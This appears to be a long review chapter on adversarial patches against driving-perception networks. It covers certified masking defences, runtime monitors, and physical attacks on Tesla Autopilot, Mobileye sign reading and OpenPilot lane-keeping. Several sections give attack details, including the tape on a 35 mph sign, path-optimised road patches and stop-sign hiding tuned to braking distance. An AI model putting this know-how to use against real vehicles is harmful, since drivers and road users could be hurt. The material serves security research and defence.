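If an image is a single row of nine pixels and a patch is two pixels wide, four three-pixel masks are enough for at least one to cover the whole patch, wherever it is. Mask A covers pixels 1 to 3, B covers 3 to 5, C covers 5 to 7 and D covers 7 to 9. In general, if each mask starts s pixels after the previous one and the patch is p pixels wide, the masks must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide, which here is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

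To certify the clean image, the procedure applies each mask alone and every pair of masks, ten combinations in all. In this example, the classifier outputs "stop" every time. An attacker then puts a patch on pixels 4 and 5, which only mask B covers completely. We assume the attacker can control the output whenever any part of the patch is visible. The table shows one set of outputs the attacker might choose.

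| First mask | Answer | Adding A | Adding B | Adding C | Adding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yield | yield | stop | yield | merge |
| B | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| C | yield | yield | stop | yield | merge |
| D | merge | merge | stop | merge | merge |

In the first round, "yield" has a majority. The defence then tests each minority answer by adding a second mask. Mask D gives "merge", but the answer changes to "stop" when mask B is added and hides the patch, so the defence discards "merge". When mask B is applied first, the patch is already hidden, and every second mask produces an image that the procedure has already checked. All four answers are "stop", so the defence returns that label.

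The attacker has no better choice, because there are only three ways for the defence to return a label:

1. All the first-round answers agree. One of them came from the mask that hides the patch, so the shared answer is correct.
2. A minority answer survives every second mask. One of those masks hides the patch and gives the correct label, so a wrong answer cannot survive.
3. No minority answer survives, and the defence returns the majority. If the majority were wrong, the correct label would be in the minority and would have survived.

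Xiang and colleagues compared the three approaches on ImageNet with a square patch covering 2% of the image. They used a vision transformer that was 84.8% accurate without a defence.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over strips | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| *PatchGuard* | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| Double masking, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |
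| Double masking, set for speed | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |

Double masking lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, because ordinary classifiers can usually recognise a partly covered object. Its main drawback is speed. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than 9 metres in the 672 milliseconds that double masking takes. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked images in parallel or checking only some video frames. *PatchCURE* (2023) can instead apply the masks to features partway through the network, which avoids repeating the earlier layers for every mask.

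### Results from 2025 and 2026

The highest recent certified accuracy is from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports 75.5% on ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image, and 84.5% clean accuracy. The best earlier certified accuracy it lists for a vision transformer is 64.9%. *CertMask* uses one round of masks, arranged so that several, usually six, hide any given patch. If the model's predictions on the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class.

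The 75.5% may not be a guarantee in the same sense as the 62.1% for double masking. The paper proves that the masks cover every position often enough, but not that the vote gives the correct answer. Suppose the model answers "stop" for the six masked images that hide the patch. An attacker who controls the other answers could make one of them "stop" and the rest "yield". "Stop" would then appear seven times, so the exact-six rule would not apply, and the majority would be "yield". The saving in time is also uncertain. By the paper's formula, the settings for a 2% patch require 1,176 masked images, while double masking with 36 masks needs at most 666 different combinations.

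Traffic signs were much harder to certify than ImageNet photographs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested double masking on German signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained networks, they could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of images. One mask can hide the symbol in the middle of a sign, and the speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits. For one of the two networks, they could certify none of the 651 speed-limit images.

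Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra training on the central masks. Certified accuracy for a ResNet-50 rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Against actual digital patches, the retrained network with the defence was 85.7% accurate. The defence slightly lowered the normally trained network's accuracy against these patches, from 76.6% to 74.6%. They trained each network once and did not print any patches.

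The test for double masking requires a clean image with a known label, but a system in use, such as a car's camera, receives unlabelled images that may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that running the test on the incoming image, with the network's own answer in place of the true label, cannot certify the image if a patch has already changed that answer. If the clean image was certifiable, the mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which contradicts the network's current answer, so the test fails. *MRCert* uses combinations of up to four masks to tell clean images from patched ones. It can certify its corrected answer for 35.1% of ImageNet images that already contain a patch 16 pixels wide.

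Some certificates give weaker guarantees and are easier to obtain. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) guarantees that the correct label stays among the network's top few answers. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) guarantees a warning instead of a correct label, and reports that its method can certify almost all the images the network classifies correctly.

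### What the certificates assume

Most of these proofs allow for only one patch, no larger than a size fixed in advance. Xiang and colleagues measured how the certified accuracy of double masking changes when the attacker has more freedom. On samples of 500 ImageNet photographs, it was 63.2% for one square patch covering 2% of the image but 45.8% for two patches of 1% each. For a single 1% patch, it fell from 68.2% to 49.8% if the patch could be any rectangle instead of a square. The defence had to use different masks in each case, so its designers need to know which kind of attack to expect. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) makes the same objection to voting over strips, citing medical images with flaws scattered over several regions.

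The assumed sizes are also small compared with the stickers that Zhao and colleagues used on the road, which covered 20% to 25% of a stop sign. Xiang and colleagues could still certify 20.5% of ImageNet photographs against a patch covering a quarter of the image, which is a high rate for a patch of that size but too low to rely on when driving.

The proofs also assume that nothing outside the patch changes, which a real sticker's shadow would violate. Each certificate covers only one image, but a car approaching a sign records many, and some may be certifiable while others are not. Levine and Feizi warned that guarantees could make users overconfident, since a defence against patches gives no guarantee against other attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

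### Extending the proofs to detectors

Most certificates apply only to classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to networks that can give an image several labels, but a detector must also locate each object. According to the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), the first provable defence for detectors was DetectorGuard, which addressed hiding attacks.

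*ObjectSeeker* (2022) guards against hiding attacks without needing to know the patch's size or shape. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image, blanks out everything on one side of each line, and runs an ordinary detector on what remains. Some of these masks remove the whole patch, so the detector has a chance to find the hidden object. The method then combines the boxes from all the masked images and removes duplicates. A separate procedure checks whether the method is certain to find a particular object whatever the patch contains. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that the method improves certified robustness by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier work, with a loss of about 1% in clean performance.

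This should work best when the patch is beside the object. If a sticker is in the middle of a stop sign, any mask of this kind that removes the sticker also removes at least half the sign. The guarantee also does not cover appearing attacks, which make a detector report false objects. A rule that keeps an object found in only some of the masked images will tend to keep false objects too.

### Monitors that flag unusual inputs

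A runtime monitor raises an alarm when something seems wrong, without changing the network. In a 2025 review, Hodge and colleagues describe monitors that check for unusual inputs, uncertainty in the network's predictions, or unsafe outputs such as a dangerous plan. They treat monitoring as part of the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. That argument holds only within the conditions the system was designed for, and a monitor is supposed to detect when the system leaves them.

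The review distinguishes inputs outside a system's intended conditions, such as a Chinese road sign for a car built for Europe, from inputs within those conditions that the network may not have learned because its training data had too few examples, such as a rare European sign. The two kinds call for different remedies. A stop sign with a sticker belongs to the second kind, because a car has to cope with marked and damaged signs. An alarm about such a sign points to a gap in what the network has learned, and the car still has to decide how to respond to the sign.

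False alarms make that decision harder. Suppose a monitor checks 30 frames a second and wrongly flags one normal frame in 10,000. That is about 11 false alarms an hour. If one frame in a million contains a dangerous anomaly and the monitor catches 95% of them, then

P(danger | alarm) = (0.95 × 10⁻⁶) / (0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.9%

so more than 99 in 100 flagged frames are harmless. Waiting for ten flagged frames in a row would remove many isolated mistakes, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 4.6 metres in that time. It would not remove a false alarm caused by something that stays in view, such as an odd billboard.

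The harm a false alarm does depends on how the vehicle responds. Hard braking can cause the accident the monitor is meant to prevent, as apparently happened to the Li Auto car beneath the billboard. Slowing down or relying more on other sensors is less harmful, but may not be enough to prevent a failure. In the simulated taxiing aircraft described earlier, slowing at each alarm prevented fewer than a third of the failures. Hodge and colleagues say that developers should decide on the immediate response to an alarm before the system goes into use.

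Xiang and colleagues objected to defences that only detect patches because an attacker could use a suspicious-looking sticker to trigger detection every time and keep the system from giving an answer. A driver can take over when this happens, but a fully driverless car has nobody to hand control to.

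## First tests on production cars and lane-keeping software, 2019 to 2021

The stop-sign experiments of 2018 went no further than recorded video. From 2019, other groups tested driver-assistance systems in production cars, where a wrong output could turn the steering wheel or change the speed. All of these systems relied on supervision by a human driver.

### Stickers on the road and Tesla's lane-keeping

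Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S 75 with version 2.5 Autopilot hardware and 2018 software. The lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, had broken into the Autopilot computer, so it could feed in images and read the network's outputs. It treated the network as a black box and searched for patterns using only those outputs. The finished stickers worked without any access to the car.

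The team began with the automatic wipers. Instead of a rain sensor, Tesla used a neural network that scored images from a wide-angle camera between 0 and 1 for how likely the windscreen was to be wet. A barely visible change to a digital image raised the score from 0.01 to 0.82. The team could not reproduce such a fine change in front of a real camera, so it displayed coarser patterns on a television and used the car's score to guide the search. The best pattern had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen. According to Electrek, Tesla replied that drivers would not face a television directly in front of the windscreen and that the result was not a safety issue.

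The team then made a real lane line disappear from the car's display by sticking patches around it, but even the smallest change that worked was conspicuous enough to alert a driver. The team concluded that it would be hard to hide a line from a moving Tesla with unobtrusive marks, and suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

A network that detects badly worn lane lines might also mistake a few other marks for a line. To test this, the team put small stickers on the road at a junction, where the normal lane markings stopped. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane line and drove into the oncoming lane. The report states that the network recognised a digital version of the false line with high confidence, but it gives neither a confidence figure nor the number of trials.

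InsideEVs reported in *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* that Tesla did not consider the problem realistic and expected the driver to take over if the car failed to recognise the lanes.

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, studied the same weakness in more detail. Several of them worked at Keen Lab, and they used the same car model, hardware and software, so their results are not an independent replication. They scored each candidate marking by

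S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_mark(x)

where x is a short list of numbers describing the marking's size, position and brightness. V_lane adds up the network's confidence over all the pixels it assigned to the false line, and V_mark adds up the brightness that the marking contributed to the camera image. A high score therefore means that a faint mark produced a strong false line. The search found effective markings in all five scenes the researchers tried, with scores from 108 on dirty ground to 579 on clean ground.

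They then drove towards real stickers, recording 60 frames from 15 metres to 3 metres away. With a suitable marking, the network detected a false line over this whole range, even though the search had not used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over different views. This may be because a plain pale stripe looks similar from near and far. The false line was weaker when the researchers turned the marking 15° or 30° away from the direction of travel.

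Finally, they let the car cross a junction at just over 40 kilometres per hour with Autosteer on. The car followed the false line and ended up 5.1 metres off course, in the oncoming lane. The paper describes one recorded run and does not state how many runs the researchers made in total.

Jing and colleagues write that the swerve took 0.918 seconds, too short for a driver to react, but the driver probably had longer. Moving 5.1 metres sideways in that time from a straight course requires an average sideways acceleration of 2 × 5.1/0.918² ≈ 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can usually provide. The figure does match a car already heading 30° off course, which would travel 10.2 metres in 0.918 seconds while moving 5.1 metres sideways.

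Tesla confirmed to the researchers that the markings could change the car's behaviour. It stressed that drivers should pay full attention while Autosteer is on, and did not mention any plan for a fix.

### A strip of tape on a speed-limit sign

The security company McAfee tested a different camera system, made by Mobileye, which supplied cameras for more than 40 million vehicles. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with the first generation of Autopilot hardware, which used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip.

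The researchers first optimised stickers to fool their own webcam-based sign classifier. When they put these stickers on a 35 mph sign, the Mobileye camera read it as 85 mph, a case of black-box transfer to a commercial product. They then removed stickers to find out how few were needed. The attack still worked with only a strip of black tape about two inches long, which extended the middle stroke of the 3.

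The Mobileye camera was therefore easier to fool than the researchers' own classifier. They had needed four stickers to mislead the classifier, and it had made few errors when stickers were placed at random. Optimisation helped the researchers find the camera's weakness, but the final alteration was simple enough to make without it. Like the "iPod" label on the apple, the tape was placed deliberately but had no optimised pixels. Dirt or damage in the same place might cause the same error.

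McAfee published the number of tests in a separate table. In the post itself, the company reports a "high rate of reproducibility" for the original stickers but gives no percentage and no confidence score from the camera.

When the driver switched on cruise control by double-tapping the lever, the misreading caused the car to set its target speed to 85 mph and begin accelerating. The driver braked well before the car reached that speed. Fortune (2020) noted that the trick depended on this sequence of events.

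McAfee reported the error to Tesla and Mobileye in autumn 2019. Neither planned to fix the existing system, but Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled such signs. In a very limited test of a 2020 vehicle with the latest camera, the researchers could not reproduce the error. Teslas by then no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read speed-limit signs at all. The finding applied to older cars still on the road. Later tests on several makes of car showed how common such errors were.

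Mobileye also argued that the altered sign could trick human drivers, according to CBS News. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration, which suggests that they still read it as 35, but nobody tested this on drivers. A person who did misread the number would probably doubt an 85 mph limit on an ordinary street. Mobileye said in a statement quoted in News Sniffer's *Hackers trick Tesla into breaking speed limit by 50mph* that future cars would combine cameras with other data, such as maps. A map that lists the correct limit would prevent this error, as long as the software gave the map priority over the camera.

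### How lane-centring software turns a picture into steering

The tape had to fool the camera only long enough to set a target speed, but an attack that pushes a car out of its lane has to keep working while the car moves. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed such an attack against OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in more than 80 car models.

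Some networks output a steering angle directly, but lane-centring software of this kind works in stages:

1. A network finds points on the left and right lane lines in the camera image. It also uses information from earlier frames, because lane lines change little from one frame to the next.
2. The software fits a smooth curve to each line and averages the two curves to get the desired path down the middle of the lane.
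3. A controller calculates the steering angle that would follow this path.
4. The car turns the steering wheel towards that angle, but only up to a fixed rate. In OpenPilot the limit was 0.25° every hundredth of a second.

Because of the limit in the last stage, an error in one frame has almost no effect. Even if the controller outputs a 90° turn, the steering angle can change by only 1.25° before the next frame arrives. Sato and colleagues calculated that this moves a car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) at most 0.3 mm sideways.

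Errors in the same direction add up much faster than this suggests. Suppose that a car moves at speed v, that the distance between its axles is L, and that its front wheels turn at a steady rate r. The steering angle then grows in proportion to time, the car's heading in proportion to time squared, and its sideways movement in proportion to time cubed:

y = v² · r · t³ / (6L)

OpenPilot limits the steering wheel to turning at 25° per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a 2.7-metre wheelbase and front wheels that turn 1° for every 15° at the steering wheel, moves sideways 0.1 millimetres in one frame, 9 centimetres in half a second and 72 centimetres in a full second. The last distance is about enough to reach the lane line on a highway.

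In normal driving, feedback prevents this build-up, as it does for the taxiing aircraft described earlier. A patch has to outweigh that correction in frame after frame, even as the swerve it causes changes the camera's position and angle relative to the patch.

### A patch optimised over a simulated path

Instead of averaging over random views, as EOT does, Sato and colleagues calculated which views the patch itself would cause. They started from an ordinary recording of a drive and repeated these steps for each frame:

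1. Convert the camera image into a view of the road from above, and add the patch.
2. Shift and rotate this view to match the simulated car's position, then convert it back into what the camera would see.
3. Run the lane-centring software on the result to get a steering angle.
4. Use a simple model of the car's motion to calculate where that steering would take it by the next frame.

They could not optimise the steering angle directly, because parts of the controller have no usable gradient. Instead, they bent the desired path that the controller tries to follow. In simplified form, an attack that pushes the car to the left solves

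minimise over P: −Σₜ Σ_d ρ′ₜ(d) + λ‖Δ‖

subject to Sₜ₊₁ = M(Sₜ, τₜ) + εₜ

- P is the patch, and Δ is the brightness it adds to a plain asphalt colour. The weight λ sets the penalty for a visible pattern.
- ρ′ₜ(d) is the leftward slope of the desired path at point d ahead of the car in frame t.
- Sₜ is the car's position, heading and speed, and τₜ is the steering angle the software chose after seeing the patch from there.
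- M is the motion model, and εₜ is random noise that keeps the patch from depending on one exact path.

After each simulated drive, the method calculated how the patch should change in every frame, averaged those changes in the view from above, updated the patch and simulated the drive again. The patch was limited to grey, dirt-like patterns darker than the lane lines, and the real lane lines remained visible on top of it.

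### Results on recorded roads

Sato and colleagues used 40 ten-second clips from real drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They tested one attack to the left and one to the right on each clip, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the simulated car moved 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a narrower local road, within 2.5 seconds. At these distances the side of the car reaches the lane line, so success means that the car has started to leave its lane, not that it has crashed.

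The attack succeeded in 78 of the 80 scenarios with the faintest patterns and in all 80 with more visible ones. It took about 0.9 seconds on average. In *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), an early version of the work, the fastest attack took 1.3 seconds.

The 2.5-second limit represents a driver's reaction time. It comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to notice a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to respond. British and other American guidance uses 3 seconds. Jing and colleagues cite shorter times, 1.2 to 1.35 seconds for unexpected events, but even these exceed 0.9 seconds. An average driver who waits for the car to swerve would therefore react too late to keep it in the lane, though perhaps not too late to avoid a collision.

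A driver could also take over on seeing the patch. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people a series of still pictures from the driver's view. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than a quarter said they would take over before the patch began to affect the steering. Survey respondents risk nothing by staying passive, though, so their answers are only a rough guide to behaviour in a real car.

The researchers also compared their attack with two simpler ones in the same scenarios. One used EOT on a single camera frame, and the other used the most effective straight white line they could find within the same area.

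| Length of road covered | Optimised over simulated path | EOT on one frame | White line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The gap between the first two columns of results is good evidence that attacks on a moving car work better when they account for the car's movement. A version of EOT that averaged over many frames might have done better, so the gap does not show that EOT is useless for this purpose. The path-based patches also did not need an exact path, as 95% of attacks still succeeded when the researchers added errors that put the car an average of 1 metre from its expected position.

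The weak results for short white lines help explain why the Keen Lab stickers worked at a junction, since a false line has to compete with any real lane lines that are visible. Sato and colleagues point out that lane-centring is designed for roads with lane lines and that Keen Lab's test took place outside those conditions, which gives Tesla's reply some support.

The table also shows that most of the main tests used patches 5.4 metres wide and up to 36 metres long, wider than the lane itself. These patches are localised only in the sense that they have definite edges, and they are much larger than a small sticker.

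The attack was white-box. Patches made for one version of OpenPilot's lane network worked on two other versions 63% of the time on average, so a software update could stop many of them from working. The researchers could not test whether the patches transferred to other commercial systems because they had no access to those systems' networks.

### Tests with paper, a simulator and a car

Sato and colleagues separately tested the steps by which a patch could cause a crash. They never drove a car over a printed patch on a real road, partly because they had no private test track.

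To test whether the pattern still worked when printed, the researchers built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's own camera at it. The software's steering angle was 24.5° to the left with the printed patch, compared with 23.4° to the left in the digital version and 0.9° to the right without the patch. The angle stayed between 20° and 25° to the left under 12 lighting conditions, and between 23° and 26° to the left from 45 camera positions. The error was therefore highly repeatable across views, but the camera was stationary for each measurement, so the steering never changed what the camera recorded.

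The researchers also tested the patch in a driving simulator, where the software's steering affected what the camera saw next. In one scene the patch was meant to steer the car into a concrete barrier, and in the other into an oncoming truck. They started the car from 18 positions in each scene and repeated every run ten times. The car crashed in all 360 runs. It first moved towards the middle of the lane, as it should, and swerved only when the patch took effect. The simulated patch was 70 metres long, about twice the length of the largest one in the main tests.

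The simulator did not include other safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking. To test these, the researchers installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove at 28 mph past cardboard boxes beside the lane. They fed the false lane positions from the simulator directly into the software. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of ten runs without it.

The lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detection that the attack had corrupted. The forward-collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact. The emergency brakes never engaged. The researchers suggest that Toyota had set them to act only when a collision was almost certain. Cardboard also reflects radar weakly, so the brakes might have responded better to a real vehicle.

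Together, these tests are strong evidence that a suitable patch could cause a crash if the driver did nothing. They leave some doubt about how often it would, because a moving car on a real road encounters shadows, dirt, wear and other traffic all at once.

The researchers tested five simple defences that clean up the image, such as compressing or blurring it. At every setting that left normal driving unaffected, at least 99% of attacks still succeeded. They thought comparing the lanes detected by the camera with a detailed map was more promising, although errors in the car's estimated position could cause false alarms.

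According to UC Irvine, where most of the team worked, the researchers informed 13 companies that develop lane-centring systems, and ten replied that they had started to investigate.

Sato and Chen (2021) compared four types of lane detection in a follow-up paper, *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. They found that the usual scores, which measure accuracy on separate images, do not reflect how robust a system is when its output steers a car. A developer who chose a network by those scores could therefore pick one that makes the car easier for an attacker to steer out of its lane.

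### Why an attacker might not bother

None of these experiments shows that anyone would want to carry out such an attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* objected that knocking over a stop sign is easier than making an optimised sticker. A fallen sign also works against every network, in any light and from any angle, whereas a sticker may not fool the one in the car. If an attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal, studying optimised patterns may tell us little about real security.

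The paper concedes that a subtle attack can have advantages, because the attacker can more easily deny responsibility and the alteration may stay in place longer before someone notices it. Anyone who knows a junction would notice that its stop sign was missing, but people who looked at McAfee's taped sign often noticed nothing.

A related reply is that a patch can mislead machines without affecting human drivers. Knocking over a sign endangers all drivers, who may then report it. If a pattern misleads only one kind of software, most traffic passes normally and nobody has a reason to report it. This could matter to an attacker who wants to harm one manufacturer or fleet. But Mobileye disputed that the taped sign would fool only machines, and people might notice a dirty-looking patch tens of metres long even if it fools no human driver.

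Attackers may also benefit from scale, because cars of the same model often run identical software, and a weakness found in one can be used wherever the others drive. The Keen Lab and McAfee tests support this to some extent, since both used ordinary cars with software that many other owners had. However, each alteration affects only one place, and someone has to go there to install it. A remote attack through a car's internet connection would scale much better. Keen Lab had also demonstrated one against Tesla, and the company fixed the flaws involved.

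On balance, the objection is convincing for stop signs and for attackers who just want to cause a crash. It is weaker for lane-keeping, because an attacker can't steer a car into oncoming traffic by removing a single object from the road. The objection also concerns only attackers' motives, and a damaged sign can cause an error without any attacker.

### Crashes on public roads

The studies of these attacks report no crash on a public road caused by an adversarial patch. McAfee called its work "highly academic", and its researcher Povolny told Fortune that it was "quite improbable" that anyone would use such an attack before cars became truly autonomous. The closest case among the errors described earlier is the Li Auto car that braked beneath a billboard and apparently caused a rear-end collision, but nobody had designed that billboard to fool a network.

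An official crash file from before December 2026 could still list an adversarial patch as a cause. Even if none does, an attack may have happened. To identify a patch as the cause, investigators would have to find it before someone removed it, suspect it, and test it on the software version the car was running when it crashed. Otherwise, they would probably attribute the crash to the driver's failure to take over.

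## From errors in single frames to failures of the whole vehicle system, 2022 to 2026

In 2021, researchers who attacked a lane-keeping system traced an error from the camera image to the car's path. Research on hiding stop signs from detectors had mostly measured only the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. From 2022, researchers began to test whether a high share would make a car drive past the sign. In simulations, the car often still stopped even when the detector missed the sign in 90% of frames.

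### Tracking and missed frames

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving software. Only about a quarter of the papers tested any effect on driving, and the share was just 7.4% for camera-based object detection, the most studied target. By comparison, every attack in a similar review of drone security had been tested on the whole system.

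Object tracking is one reason to doubt per-frame rates. A tracker is software that links detections from one frame to the next. It starts a track once the detector has found an object in several consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after R consecutive frames without a detection. Until then, the car behaves as if the object were still there.

Suppose R is 40 and an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames, each independently of the others. The chance that the detector misses the sign in all of 40 given frames is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. At a 98% success rate, the chance is only 45%. With R = 6, the setting in Baidu's Apollo driving software, an attack with a 90% success rate has a 53% chance of hiding the sign in all six frames, so an attack that is harmless in one car can be dangerous in another.

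Shen and colleagues built a simulation platform and tested three of the stop-sign attacks from 2018 and 2019 on it: ShapeShifter, RP2 and the stickers by Zhao's group. They used 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it made the car cross the stop line only at 10 mph, not at 15 to 30 mph. The other two attacks never made it cross. The detector had already found the sign from further away, and the car's software was still tracking it when the patterns began to work. At 10 mph, the car spent enough frames near the sign for that track to expire.

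For ShapeShifter, the researchers also compared detections in the simulator with those from 20 real drives. The average correlation was 0.75, so the simulator approximated real driving reasonably well, though imperfectly.

### Hidden stop signs and a simulated car

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, published by an overlapping team in 2023, used more realistic detection rates. The researchers printed full-size altered signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them from the driving lane, from 45 metres away down to 4. They measured how often a detector found each sign in nine distance bands. They then fed a simulated car detections of an ordinary sign, randomly deleting some to match the measured rates. The rest of the software, including the tracker, planner and speed control, ran in a closed loop.

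The table shows results from ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. FTE is a 2022 attack on sign detectors.

| Attack | Detector | Average share of frames missed | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| Zhao's stickers | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| Zhao's stickers | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

Braking distance explains much of this. A car at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs

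d = v² / (2a)

to stop. With a = 6 m/s², that is about 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. To make the car run the sign, an attack has to keep the track from existing when the car reaches that point. Hiding the sign afterwards makes no difference, because the car can no longer stop in time. At 15 to 20 metres, YOLO v3 still found the sign with Zhao's stickers in 90.4% of frames.

The 71.2% for RP2 also overstates the pattern's effect, because it averages all nine distance bands, and beyond 20 metres YOLO v2 did not detect the clean sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. RP2 reduced detection only within 10 metres, which is too late for the attack to succeed even at 25 mph.

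The researchers then redesigned the attacks to account for how a car approaches a sign. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns over a range of apparent sign sizes, weighting every size equally. But a sign's apparent size s is proportional to 1/distance, so a car moving at constant speed records far more frames in which the sign appears small than frames in which it appears large. The number of frames near size s is proportional to 1/s². The researchers weighted the sizes accordingly and included only the distances between the braking point and the furthest point at which the detector could find the sign.

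With both changes, the simulated car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average, at speeds where it always stopped for a clean sign. The rate ranged from 10% for FTE against YOLO v5 at 25 mph, where the attack also needed a smoother pattern, to 100% for the same attack at 35 mph. The average share of frames in which the detector missed the sign rose by only about a third. Most of the gain came from making the detector fail at the distances that matter for stopping.

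The zeros in the table also depend on the car's settings. If the car brakes more gently, at 3.4 m/s², it needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and at that distance FTE hid the sign from YOLO v5 almost completely. With this gentler braking and two different tracker settings, the original FTE pattern made the car drive past the sign without stopping in 20% and 50% of runs. The result also did not extend to pedestrians, where an unmodified T-shirt pattern from an earlier study led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs.

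Random deletion may also have made the attacks look weaker. Zhao and colleagues had found that a detector's misses come in clusters, and long clusters make a track expire. Deleting detections independently breaks up these clusters. The attacks were white-box, and the researchers did not test a real car.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this result as a central reason for testing attacks on real hardware in a closed loop. Other researchers still judge attacks only by their effect on the detector. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian from an approaching car. The detector identified the pedestrian with more than 90% confidence when they held blank paper, but missed them when they held a printed patch. The researchers tested only at close range because they considered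 attacks from further away unlikely to be dangerous. The braking calculation supports the opposite view, because the car may already have braked for a pedestrian whom the detector misses only at close range.

### Measuring patches on real signs and from many positions

Per-frame rates can also be too high because the test images are too easy. In 2023, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, tested digital patches on photographs of 14,651 real road signs. For each sign, they calculated the perspective from points on its edge and estimated the lighting from its darker and brighter pixels. They then adjusted the patch P to

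P′ = αP + β

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. To choose these methods, they compared the results with 44 pairs of photographs, which showed 11 real signs in four settings each, with and without a printed patch.

They made one white-box patch for each type of sign and counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the sign or mislabelled it. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a clean drawing of a sign pasted onto different backgrounds, as many earlier studies had done. The small patch was 10 inches square, and the large one was two 10-by-20-inch rectangles. The patches would cover about 9% and 37% of a stop sign 36 inches wide.

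| Detector | Small patch, drawn sign | Small patch, real sign | Large patch, drawn sign | Large patch, real sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Small patches were about half as successful on real signs as on drawn ones. Lighting mattered more than perspective. Leaving out the lighting step raised the success rate by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. The drawn signs were also a poor guide to which types of sign were most vulnerable.

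Hingun and colleagues concluded that patches may be less of a threat than people had believed. This is fair for small patches, but the large ones still succeeded on more than four-fifths of real signs. Training the detectors on patched images cut the small patch's success rate to between 0.1% and 12.7%. The researchers were surprised by how well this worked and called for more research before anyone relied on it. One retrained detector did better on patched signs than on clean ones, which suggests it had partly learned to recognise the patches.

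Each photograph in this benchmark shows a sign from one position. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, instead reconstructed real scenes from many photographs, using a method that represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and can draw it from new positions. They attached a fixed patch to an object in the reconstruction and generated 2,457 views of each scene. Their result is a region, which they call the operational envelope:

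E = {θ : the attack succeeds under viewing condition θ}

where θ includes the camera's distance, angle and zoom. This describes repeatability more fully than one average, because it gives the positions from which the error recurs.

To check the method, they printed patches, photographed them in seven scenes and compared the patches' success rates with those in the reconstructions. They also tested the common shortcut of warping a flat patch and pasting it into the picture. The table shows some of the conditions.

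| Distance and angle | Real photographs | Reconstructed scene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m, 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
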